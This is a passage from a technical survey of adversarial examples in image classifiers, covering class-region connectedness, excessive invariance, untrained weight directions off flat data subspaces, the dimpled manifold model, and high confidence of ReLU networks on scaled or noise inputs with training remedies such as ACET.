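Balasubramanian and colleagues ran ordinary attacks on the normal ResNet-50 using 1,000 pairs of images, then measured its confidence along the straight line from each altered image to the photograph whose class it had been altered to match. The network was confident at both ends, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in the middle. Confidence fell less in the digit experiments, where it stayed at or above 0.45 along the straight paths for the altered 1s and 5s.

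The valley shows only that an attack which looks for a single wrongly labelled image may find one with no straight connection to the rest of the class. A bent path could still connect the altered terrier to the other "goose" images. Fawzi and colleagues joined altered photographs to real ones in all 1,000 of their attempts, using bent paths where necessary, although they used CaffeNet. Testing connectedness with straight lines and ordinary adversarial examples will therefore overcount separate regions.

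Level set traversal uses gradients, so it requires complete knowledge of the network. On one graphics processor, 400 steps took about 102 seconds for a batch of 100 images. This is four times as long as an ordinary attack with 100 steps, or about the same time per step. As with the digits, an attacker who only wants a wrong label does not need the path. The path is more useful for describing the network, because it shows that images close to terriers that the network confidently labels as geese belong to the same region as real geese.

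### Different images with the same logits

A classifier should ignore many changes to an image, such as a little noise or a slightly different background. It must ignore some changes, because it maps 150,528 input values to only 1,000 logits. A network built from ReLUs, such as ResNet-50, is linear in a small neighbourhood around almost any image. Within that neighbourhood, at least 149,529 independent directions leave every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend on only 999 differences between logits. Wider hidden layers cannot reduce this minimum, because the limit comes from the output layer. Ignoring changes becomes harmful when some of them alter what the image shows, for example from a goose to a terrier.

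Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance and demonstrate it with an invertible classifier. The network has as many outputs as inputs, and its outputs determine the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs serve as logits, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining outputs from another and ran the network backwards. This produced an image that looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits, and therefore the same 1,000 probabilities, as the first. The network was a competent classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% against 24.7% for ResNet-50.

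By the same argument used for the connectedness theorem, an invertible network of this kind must have connected class regions. Gradually replacing the ignored outputs of one photograph with those of another also gives a path of constant confidence. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradients to produce images with nearly matching logits for ResNet-152 too, a larger relative of ResNet-50 that is neither invertible nor narrow, which suggests that the problem is not limited to invertible networks.

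They attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to label the training images but not for using the rest. To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit, and left it out of the test images. Their invertible network misclassified none of the training images but 57% of the test images. They then changed the loss to penalise any information about the class in the outputs that the classifier ignores. With this loss, the same architecture, at the same width, still misclassified 35% of the test images.

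### Adversarial training and excessive invariance

If adversarial training permits changes large enough to alter what a person sees in an image, the network learns to ignore differences that should affect its prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that resisting harmless changes will conflict with detecting meaningful ones as long as pixel distance fails to match human judgements of similarity. Some harmless changes to an image are then larger than the smallest change that turns it into something else. A network that resists every change up to the size of the harmless ones will miss that smaller, meaningful change, but if it resists only smaller changes, the harmless ones can still cause errors.

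They tested this on MNIST by altering digits until people read them differently, such as turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Forty people then labelled the results. One network had a mathematical guarantee that its labels for 87% of test images would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but when a change turned one digit into another, the guaranteed label was wrong.

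Undefended networks did better. When changes of up to 0.3 per pixel made people read a digit differently, an undefended network agreed with their new reading 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did. The sample was small, because only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts and about a quarter of the 50 manual ones changed people's reading. But when the researchers trained a series of networks against gradually larger changes, agreement with people fell as resistance rose. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though not enough to match the undefended network when large changes were allowed.

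The results for ImageNet are less clear. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse, mainly because the average confidence over the triangles rose from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50. The comparison is not quite fair, because the adversarially trained network's triangles stop further from their targets. In a separate test on the normal ResNet-50, the researchers stopped the program early. The triangle average was 0.70 after 200 steps, when the typical difference from the target was 13 grey levels, and 0.61 after 300 steps, when the difference was 5. The adversarially trained network's difference was 7.4, so the fair comparison for its 0.83 is a value between 0.61 and 0.70. Part of the increase remains, and it is more notable because this network is less confident at the source.

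For DeiT-S, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.59, roughly in line with the drop in confidence at the source. Adversarial training also made it harder to reach a close copy of the target with either network. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarially trained networks rarely give nearly identical logits to images that people see as different. An adversarially trained network can keep high confidence over a larger area around an image, and its logits can still reflect more of what people see.

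Later studies compare networks with human vision through metamers, images that differ physically but produce the same response. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues, who generated images to match the activity in successive layers of more than a dozen kinds of network. Images matched to the deeper layers looked like noise, and people recognised them hardly better than chance. Adversarial training narrowed the gap with human vision more than any other method the researchers tried, but did not close it.

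It is uncertain how much of this is peculiar to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several convolutional networks at once can look natural and recognisable, even for deep layers. This suggests that each network ignores different things and that combining networks cancels many of them out. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found some overlap between models that combine vision and language. When part of an image was blurred, the images on which one model was insensitive to the change tended to be the same for other models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 over 15 pairs. The researchers suspect that this is because developers train the models' vision components in a similar way. The two studies measure different things, but the correlation is far enough below 1 for both explanations to be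 partly right.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) adds that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the layer and on how the training limits changes to the images. When the limit applied to the total squared change, the images that a network treated as equivalent were easier to interpret than those of a normal network, but less so in deeper layers. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the images remained easy to interpret, at least for other networks with the same kind of training.

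### What width permits and what training produces

ResNet-50 is five times as wide as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, yet every test of its class regions so far is consistent with one connected region per class. Their theorem gives no reason to expect that a wide network will separate the parts of a class.

The usual loss provides no such reason either, because it is computed only on the training images. In the two-unit example, a third unit cut the join only because its weight had the right sign and size. With that weight set to zero, the wider network would have kept the join and still labelled all the training data correctly.

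Some training methods encourage connected regions. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with equally blended labels. When both images come from the same class, the blend keeps that class's label, so the network is directly trained to predict that class along the straight line between them. In the region-count experiments, Li and colleagues found that mixup reduced the number of regions along a line and improved accuracy on new images. A developer who wanted disconnected regions would have to give up some of this accuracy gain or provide training examples that show where one part of a class should end.

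None of these experiments varied a network's width alone, so a narrower ResNet-50 might have longer or more confident paths than the standard one. The ImageNet results do show that a layer wider than the input is not enough to prevent such paths.

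## Data on a flat subspace: directions that training leaves uncorrected

The corner pixels of an MNIST image are black (value 0) in every training example, so a weight that multiplies a corner pixel has no effect on the network's output for any training image. Training therefore never changes this weight, and it keeps its random initial value. If someone later brightens the pixel, the logits change by an amount unrelated to digits.

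The same can happen in directions that involve many pixels at once. Suppose all training inputs lie in a flat subspace P, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that training leaves the first layer's weights at their initial values in every direction at right angles to P, and that a relatively small move in such a direction can flip the predicted label.

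### Why part of the weights never changes

Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and computes a single score:

N(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + uₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x)

Each wᵢ is the list of weights with which unit i multiplies the input. A positive score means one class (y = 1) and a negative score the other (y = −1). The loss for a training example is log(1 + exp(−yN(x))), which is the cross-entropy for two classes. Its gradient with respect to wᵢ is

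−y · uᵢ · aᵢ / (1 + exp(yN(x))) · x

where aᵢ is 1 if unit i is active (has a positive input) and 0 if not. Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so each training example moves wᵢ along the line of its own input. Gradient descent adds up many such moves, and the total change in wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs. A weighted sum of vectors in P also lies in P. The part of wᵢ at right angles to P is therefore the same after training as before, whatever the labels and however long training lasts.

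This argument also holds if training changes the output weights uᵢ, and for the first layer of a deeper network, where the gradient is still a number times x. It can fail for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate separately, because the rescaled step may point out of P.

### A three-dimensional example

In this invented example, the blue training points are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the red ones are (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). All four lie in the plane x₃ = 0. The network has two hidden units and computes the score ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x). It predicts blue when the score is positive. The initial weights are w₁ = (0.1, 0, −0.6) and w₂ = (−0.1, 0, 0.9).

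Only the first unit is active on the blue points. These points sum to (2, 0, 0), so each training step increases the first number in w₁ and leaves the other two unchanged. The red points likewise decrease the first number in w₂. Suppose training stops at w₁ = (0.3, 0, −0.6) and w₂ = (−0.3, 0, 0.9).

Within the plane, the score is exactly 0.3x₁, so the boundary lies halfway between the classes, as far from the data as possible. The blue point (1, 1, 0) would have to move a distance of 1 within the plane to reach the boundary, but only 0.4 if it moved straight up. At (1, 1, 0.5), the score is −0.15 and the label is red. Red points change label when they move down. For example, (−1, 1, −1) has a score of 0.3 and is blue.

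No data lie above or below the plane, so nothing in the training set connects "up" with red. If the initial weights on x₃ had been 0.6 and −0.9, the blue points would have turned red when moved down instead of up.

### How far the input has to move

Melamed and colleagues study networks with d inputs whose training data lie in a subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions. They draw each first-layer weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, fix the output weights at 1/√m or −1/√m, and train only the first layer. For an input x₀ in P, let k be the number of active units whose output weights oppose its current label. If ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), then with high probability a move at right angles to P flips the label, and its length is at most

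8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)

The direction of this move is the sum of the untrained parts of the opposing units' weights minus the sum of those of the supporting units. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so moving in this direction raises the input of each opposing unit and lowers that of each supporting unit. The same direction works for every input in P with the same label, and the reverse direction works for inputs with the other label.

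The network is easier to fool when the data misses more dimensions, but the effect is limited. The bound doubles if ℓ drops from nearly d to d/4. The number of hidden units affects the bound only through m/k, which is about 4 if half the units are active and half of those oppose the label, so a layer ten times as wide with the same proportions would have the same bound.

However, the condition on ℓ limits the theorem to networks much narrower than their input. With 784 inputs and data in a ten-dimensional subspace, it allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of their proof. In one of their experiments, a network with 400 hidden units and only three inputs showed the same effect, so the effect does not seem to require a narrow network.

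The guaranteed distance is also large, about 45 times the score when m/k = 4 and nearly all dimensions are missing. For a score of 1, the distance is therefore about 45, while two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart. For ordinary image sizes, the evidence has to come from experiments, because the bound becomes useful only for much larger inputs. The length of a typical input grows with √d, while the scores of the training points closest to the boundary grow far more slowly.

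### Smaller initial weights and a weight penalty

If leftover initial weights cause the problem, one remedy is to make them smaller. Melamed and colleagues prove that the score's slope perpendicular to P is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. For 784 inputs, dividing the usual standard deviation by about 40 is enough to make the necessary move comparable in length to the input. In the three-dimensional example, dividing the initial weights on x₃ by ten raises the boundary above the blue points from a height of 0.4 to 4.

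The other remedy is to add a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each training step of size η then multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ, and fitting the data does not counteract this shrinkage. The shrinkage can be slow. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values in one of their experiments, a 40-fold reduction would take about 37,000 steps.

They tried both remedies on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane, training all layers of a network with 100 hidden units. After ordinary training, the boundary passed close to the line on either side. Dividing the initial weights by three or adding the penalty moved the boundary much further away. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

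The next experiments used three-layer networks trained either on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space or on MNIST images projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. Shrinking the first layer's initial weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks at right angles to the data subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks within it.

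Unprojected MNIST images vary a little in many directions beyond the main ones, so they are not flat in this sense. The top 86 directions contain 90% of the variance, and the top 153 contain 95%. Training corrects the weights in the low-variance directions, but slowly. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that gradient descent converges much more slowly in off-manifold directions, so in practice training ends with a fragile decision boundary even where the best possible one would be robust.

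Adding noise to the training inputs would provide more signal for training these weights. In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) analyse this approach for data in a linear subspace and warn that the noise also has side effects on training.

### Codimension and nearest neighbours

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested whether a higher codimension (more directions off the data manifold) makes networks easier to fool. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, and added more and more input dimensions in which all the data were zero. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose.

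They also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The second row of the table gives the calculated share for random changes.

| Codimension | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial changes within 10° of a right angle to the circle | 88% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Random changes | 11% | 41% | 92% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 1, the space is the plane of the circles, and the direction at right angles to one circle leads towards or away from the other. At codimension 10, the attacks clearly tend to move points off the circle. At codimensions 100 and 500, almost any change is nearly at right angles to the circle, so we can learn little about the network from the high percentages.

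The main objection to codimension as an explanation comes from the same experiments, in which a nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the attacks used on the networks almost perfectly at every codimension. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. When the data are flat, moving an input a distance h at right angles to the subspace adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one stays the closest. In the three-dimensional example, this classifier would label every point above or below a blue training point blue. A higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to move an input off the subspace, but these moves can change the label only if the classifier's output depends on those directions.

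Training on adversarial examples did not fully solve the problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two parallel planes 2 units apart and trained networks against changes of length up to 1 around 450 training points. Changes shorter than 1 still fooled the networks, and were easier to find at high codimension. Networks trained on 6,498 points were more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

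### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe the shape of the boundary near the data in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their main illustration, red and blue clusters form a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The trained network's boundary was a nearly horizontal surface that stayed close to the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it below the red clusters and above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls that one might expect between the clusters.

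"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into a fast phase, in which the decision boundary moves close to the sheet on which the images lie, and a slower one, in which the boundary forms dimples that put the training images on the correct side. If the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, shallow dimples are enough to get the labels right, but the other class is then only a short distance above or below every image. Adversarial changes would then lead off the sheet, away from all real images, which would also explain why they look like noise and not like the target class.

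The boundary in the three-dimensional example has the same form, running above the blue points and below the red ones, but in that example the slope off the plane comes from the initial weights. Shamir and colleagues claim that training produces large slopes in these directions. According to the derivation above, training cannot do this systematically when the output weights are fixed, as in their illustration, and the sheet passes through the origin. Their sheet is at height 0.5, so the training inputs have a vertical component and the vertical weights can change.

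The evidence from real images is weaker than the illustration. Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with autoencoders and divided the length of each adversarial change by the length of its on-manifold part. A higher ratio than for a random direction would indicate that adversarial changes point off the manifold more than chance would explain.

| Dataset | Dimensions of approximate manifold | Ratio for a random direction | Measured ratio |
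|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Only CIFAR-10 shows such a preference, and it is slight. They also found that the on-manifold part contributed just 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the logits. But when a locally linear network is attacked along its gradient, that contribution equals the on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length, which is about 7%, 3% and 3% here. A network whose slopes were unrelated to the manifold would give similar figures.

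The fast first phase is also harder to see in high dimensions. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data, but it was already small at the start.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew, so they did not have to approximate it. The dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. After an ordinary attack, the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction.

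Stutz and colleagues then attacked the networks by changing only the position, shear, size and rotation of a letter. These on-manifold attacks also produced errors, but these were much harder to find and usually required larger changes to the pixels. As the number of training images grew, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together with the test error, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, and that more data of the same kind will not remove ordinary adversarial examples.

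Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) present the strongest case for errors on the manifold in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points from two nested spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

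They also proved that, for any classifier with even a tiny error rate on the inner sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that covers a small fixed share of it. For an error rate of one in 1,000, their formula gives an average distance to the nearest error of at most about 0.14 in 500 dimensions. In 20 dimensions it gives about 0.7, which is not small compared with the sphere's radius of 1. Their attack found no errors on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions.

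Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that even millions of points sample such a large sphere too sparsely. The dimension of the manifold may be a more important difference between the sphere and images. If images have an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less, the effect that Gilmer and colleagues describe should be weak within the image manifold. Adversarial examples exist both on and off the manifold, but for images the ones closest to the original are mostly off it, if only because most directions lead off it.

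### Curved data and deeper networks

The derivation requires data that leave some directions unused. A curved manifold can have few dimensions and still use many directions, as the rotated 1s do. A direction that leads off the curve at one image may lie along it at another, so training adjusts the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved manifolds open, and no later theorem appears to have settled it.

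Uncorrected first-layer weights cannot fully explain why convolutional networks are also easy to fool. A first-layer filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and patches of real photographs vary in all 27 directions. Training can therefore correct every part of the filter, even if the full images leave many directions unused.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that a single short gradient step on the input changes the sign of an untrained deep convolutional network's output with probability at least 0.95 when the weights are random. The ratio of the step's length to the input's length shrinks as one over the square root of the input dimension. The proof covers smooth activation functions but not the ReLU, and it does not establish how much of this sensitivity remains after training.

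*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports measurements on trained networks that found 50 mutually orthogonal adversarial directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The search stopped at 50, so there may be many more. If the image manifold has at most 40 dimensions, these directions cannot all lie along it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with confidence above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the same method gave about 10 for real images of a class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the estimated dimension of the high-confidence set was more than 130,000 out of 150,528.

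The researchers started each sample from static, which varies in every dimension, and changed it until the confidence passed 0.9. A measured dimension close to the maximum therefore largely reflects how little the static had to change. In a similar test of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as a real description.

Their comparison of 18 networks is more informative. Networks with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, and images lay further from those sets. But robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects inputs with unusually high confidence for these networks but ordinary inputs for the rest, which could explain part of the correlation.

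## Inputs scaled far from the data: high confidence in ReLU networks of any width

Multiplying every pixel of an image by the same factor keeps the pattern and moves the image along a straight line away from the all-black image. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a network with ReLUs or leaky ReLUs assigns some class a probability close to 1 for almost every starting image if the factor is large enough. The theorem covers networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling, so, unlike the connectedness theorem, it applies to ResNet-50.

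### Why confidence tends to 1

When the sign of each hidden unit's input is fixed, every ReLU or leaky ReLU multiplies its input by a constant. Each logit is then an affine function of the image, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ combinations of signs, so it consists of finitely many affine pieces.

Each piece is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. The inputs that make a first-layer unit positive form a half-space. Once the signs of the first-layer units are fixed, the input to each second-layer unit is also an affine function of the image, so its sign defines another half-space. The same holds for later layers.

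The two-unit network has four pieces, which meet at (0, 10):

| Piece | Blue logit |
|---|---|
| Above | 4x₂ − 40 |
| Right | 18x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 22 |
| Left | −18x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 22 |
| Below | 0.4x₂ − 4 |

For any input x, the points αx trace a ray from the origin as α grows from zero. Once the ray leaves a piece it cannot return, because a convex piece that contains two points of the ray also contains every point between them. There are only finitely many pieces, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

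In that last piece, class k has some list of weights vₖ and a constant cₖ, and its logit at αx is

α(vₖ·x) + cₖ

Let k be the class with the largest slope vₖ·x. Its lead over every other class grows linearly with α, whatever the constants are. The softmax probability of k is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum is over the other classes. Each term shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

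The ray through (1, 0) consists of the points (a, 0). In the two-unit network, it starts in the lower piece, where the blue logit is −4, and enters the right-hand piece at a = 1. From there on, the gap between the blue and red logits is 20(0.9a − 1.1), which grows from 14 at the near edge of the blue data to 32 at the far edge. At a = 10, seven units beyond the last blue example, the gap is 158, so the network is more confident in blue there than anywhere in the blue data.

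The slope vₖ·x is the logit the network would give x if all its biases were zero, because the biases become negligible as the input grows. For (1, 0) and blue, this is 20(1 − 0.1) = 18, as in the table.

The theorem does not specify how far away the last piece begins, but in experiments, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that trained ReLU networks become linear along such rays almost immediately outside the range of the training data.

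The proof holds for layers of any width, provided the number of units is finite. A ray may cross more linear pieces in a wider network, but it eventually stays in one. Width can still affect which labels occur far from the data. In a narrow network, every connected part of every class region extends to infinity, whereas a wider network can confine a class to a bounded region.

### When the condition fails

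The proof works only if one class has a larger slope than all the others, so the theorem requires that no piece gives two classes identical weights. If the weights differ, two slopes are equal only for directions in a flat set of lower dimension, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of lying in it.

Small networks can easily break the condition, although Hein and colleagues call it very weak and find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would break it. The three-unit network from the earlier example breaks it above the data, where its blue logit stays at −40 and both classes therefore have only zero weights. The confidence in red stays constant with distance there, but it is already so close to 1 that breaking the condition doesn't help.

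Other exceptions are more useful. Suppose the two-unit network has ReLUs instead of leaky ReLUs, and a red logit of 2. It still labels all the training data correctly. In the wedge below (0, 10), both units are off, so the blue logit is 0 and the confidence in red stays at 0.88 however far down the input moves. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, warn that unfamiliar inputs can switch off a whole layer, particularly in networks that have learned to be unsure about such inputs.

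Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that confidence also tends to 1 when only one input feature is scaled, provided that the last linear piece has no zero weights and no two classes give the scaled feature the same weight. This version suits tables of medical measurements, where one value might be extreme and the rest normal.

They also considered groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, and proved that several common measures of uncertainty level off at fixed values instead of continuing to rise with distance. If the probability of blue tends to 1 in three of five networks and to 0 in the other two, the average tends to 0.6. If it tends to 1 in all five, the average does too, so averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree.

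### Scaling noise images

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on networks trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They generated images of random noise and looked for the smallest factor, starting from 1, by which they could multiply each image to bring the network's confidence to 99.9%. Scaled images usually contain values above 1, so they also moved these values back into the valid range and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%.

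| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The first column agrees with the theorem and shows that the scaling factors needed are modest. But none of the scaled images is a possible photograph. The brightest of 784 random pixels is typically about 0.999, so almost any increase in scale pushes it out of the valid range. Within that range, the gaps between logits are bounded, so the confidence stays below some ceiling. The theorem does not give a value for this ceiling, and one as high as 0.9999999 would not prevent overconfident predictions.

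The second column matters more in practice because it concerns valid images, but the theorem does not explain it, because cutting off values above 1 takes an image off its ray. At a scaling factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values become exactly 1, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered darker specks. The networks were highly confident about these pictures too. Hein and colleagues do not report how many of the noise images exceeded 95% confidence before scaling, so the scaling may not explain the whole effect.

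The theorem matters most where inputs have no natural limit, as with some laboratory values, or where a faulty sensor can give readings above the usual range. A range check would catch many of these inputs before they reach the network. Temperature scaling would not prevent the high confidence, because it divides all the logits by a constant and the gaps between them would still grow without limit as the input is scaled up.

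### Radial basis function networks

Some classifiers do become unsure far from their data. Hein and colleagues give the example of radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits depend on the distance between the input and each training point xₗ:

fₖ(x) = sum over l of wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each training point contributes a bump that fades with distance, and a larger γ makes the bumps narrower. If r is the distance to the nearest training point, no exponential is larger than exp(−γr²). Let A be the largest sum of absolute weight differences between any two classes. Then no two logits differ by more than A·exp(−γr²), which shrinks towards zero as r grows, so with K classes the probability of each class approaches 1/K.

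This argument gives an explicit distance. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

An RBF network can separate the red and blue rectangles with one bump at the centre of each:

blue logit = 10·exp(−‖x − (2.5, 0)‖²) + 10·exp(−‖x + (2.5, 0)‖²)

red logit = 10·exp(−‖x‖²)

It labels all three rectangles correctly. With γ = 1, A = 30, K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of about 2.71. At any point further than this from all three centres, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51. The point (5, 0) is just inside that distance, and the confidence there is 0.505. At the same point, the two-unit network's blue logit is 68.

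The fading is also a drawback, because a new photograph of a dog may be far from every training photograph in pixel distance, and a network with narrow bumps would then classify it with low confidence too. Wider bumps avoid this, but they also extend the network's confidence further into regions without training data.

Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem. Later work obtained such guarantees by changing the architecture. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) adds a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class.

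### Training for low confidence on noise

For images, Hein and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the architecture alone. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) shows the network noise images alongside the training images and penalises it for being confident about them. The loss is

cross-entropy on the training images + λ · average over noise images Z of [largest log-confidence at any u within ε of Z]

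The penalty is smallest when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. For each noise image, the program searches for a nearby image u that maximizes the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.3 in total over 40 small steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence at u. With λ = 1, half of the images in each training step are noise.

A simpler version, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), omits the search and penalises confidence on the noise images themselves. Both versions generate half of the noise images from random pixels and half by shuffling the pixels of training images, then blur them all and restore their contrast.

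The table gives average confidence on several kinds of input. "Adversarial noise" means noise images that a 200-step attack has altered to raise the network's confidence. The adversarial examples come from the network's own test images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| | Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
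| | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| | EMNIST letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| | Adversarial examples | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| | SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
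| | Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Simple augmentation (CEDA) is enough to lower confidence on ordinary noise. On CIFAR-10, however, small adversarial changes to the noise raise the CEDA network's confidence back to 0.985, while the ACET network's confidence stays close to the minimum of 0.1. The results on SVHN and CIFAR-100 are similar, but on MNIST CEDA alone withstands the attack.

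Neither method reduced accuracy much. Switching from plain training to ACET lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.87% to 8.44% and raised it on MNIST from 0.51% to 0.66%.

The benefit extends to some images that look nothing like the noise, such as clothing for a digit classifier. It largely disappears when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. The MNIST network is almost as confident about letters after ACET as before, and the CIFAR-10 network's confidence in CIFAR-100 images does not change. Some of the confidence in letters is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero. But blurred noise has little in common with letters or classrooms, so the network learns little about them from training on it.

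Replacing the noise with real images does not solve this by itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an ACET digit classifier with 50 million varied photographs in place of noise, and its confidence on images of letters still averaged 75%. Their method computes a guaranteed upper limit on the network's confidence around each unfamiliar training image and trains the network to lower that limit. This reduced average confidence on letters to 27%, although the network had never seen a letter in training.

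The effect on adversarial examples is surprising, because ACET never trains on them. Hein and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples usually lie off the data manifold and therefore count as unfamiliar inputs. But lower average confidence does not necessarily make them detectable. On CIFAR-10, a random test image had higher confidence than a random adversarial example only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure was 78% on SVHN and 69% on MNIST.

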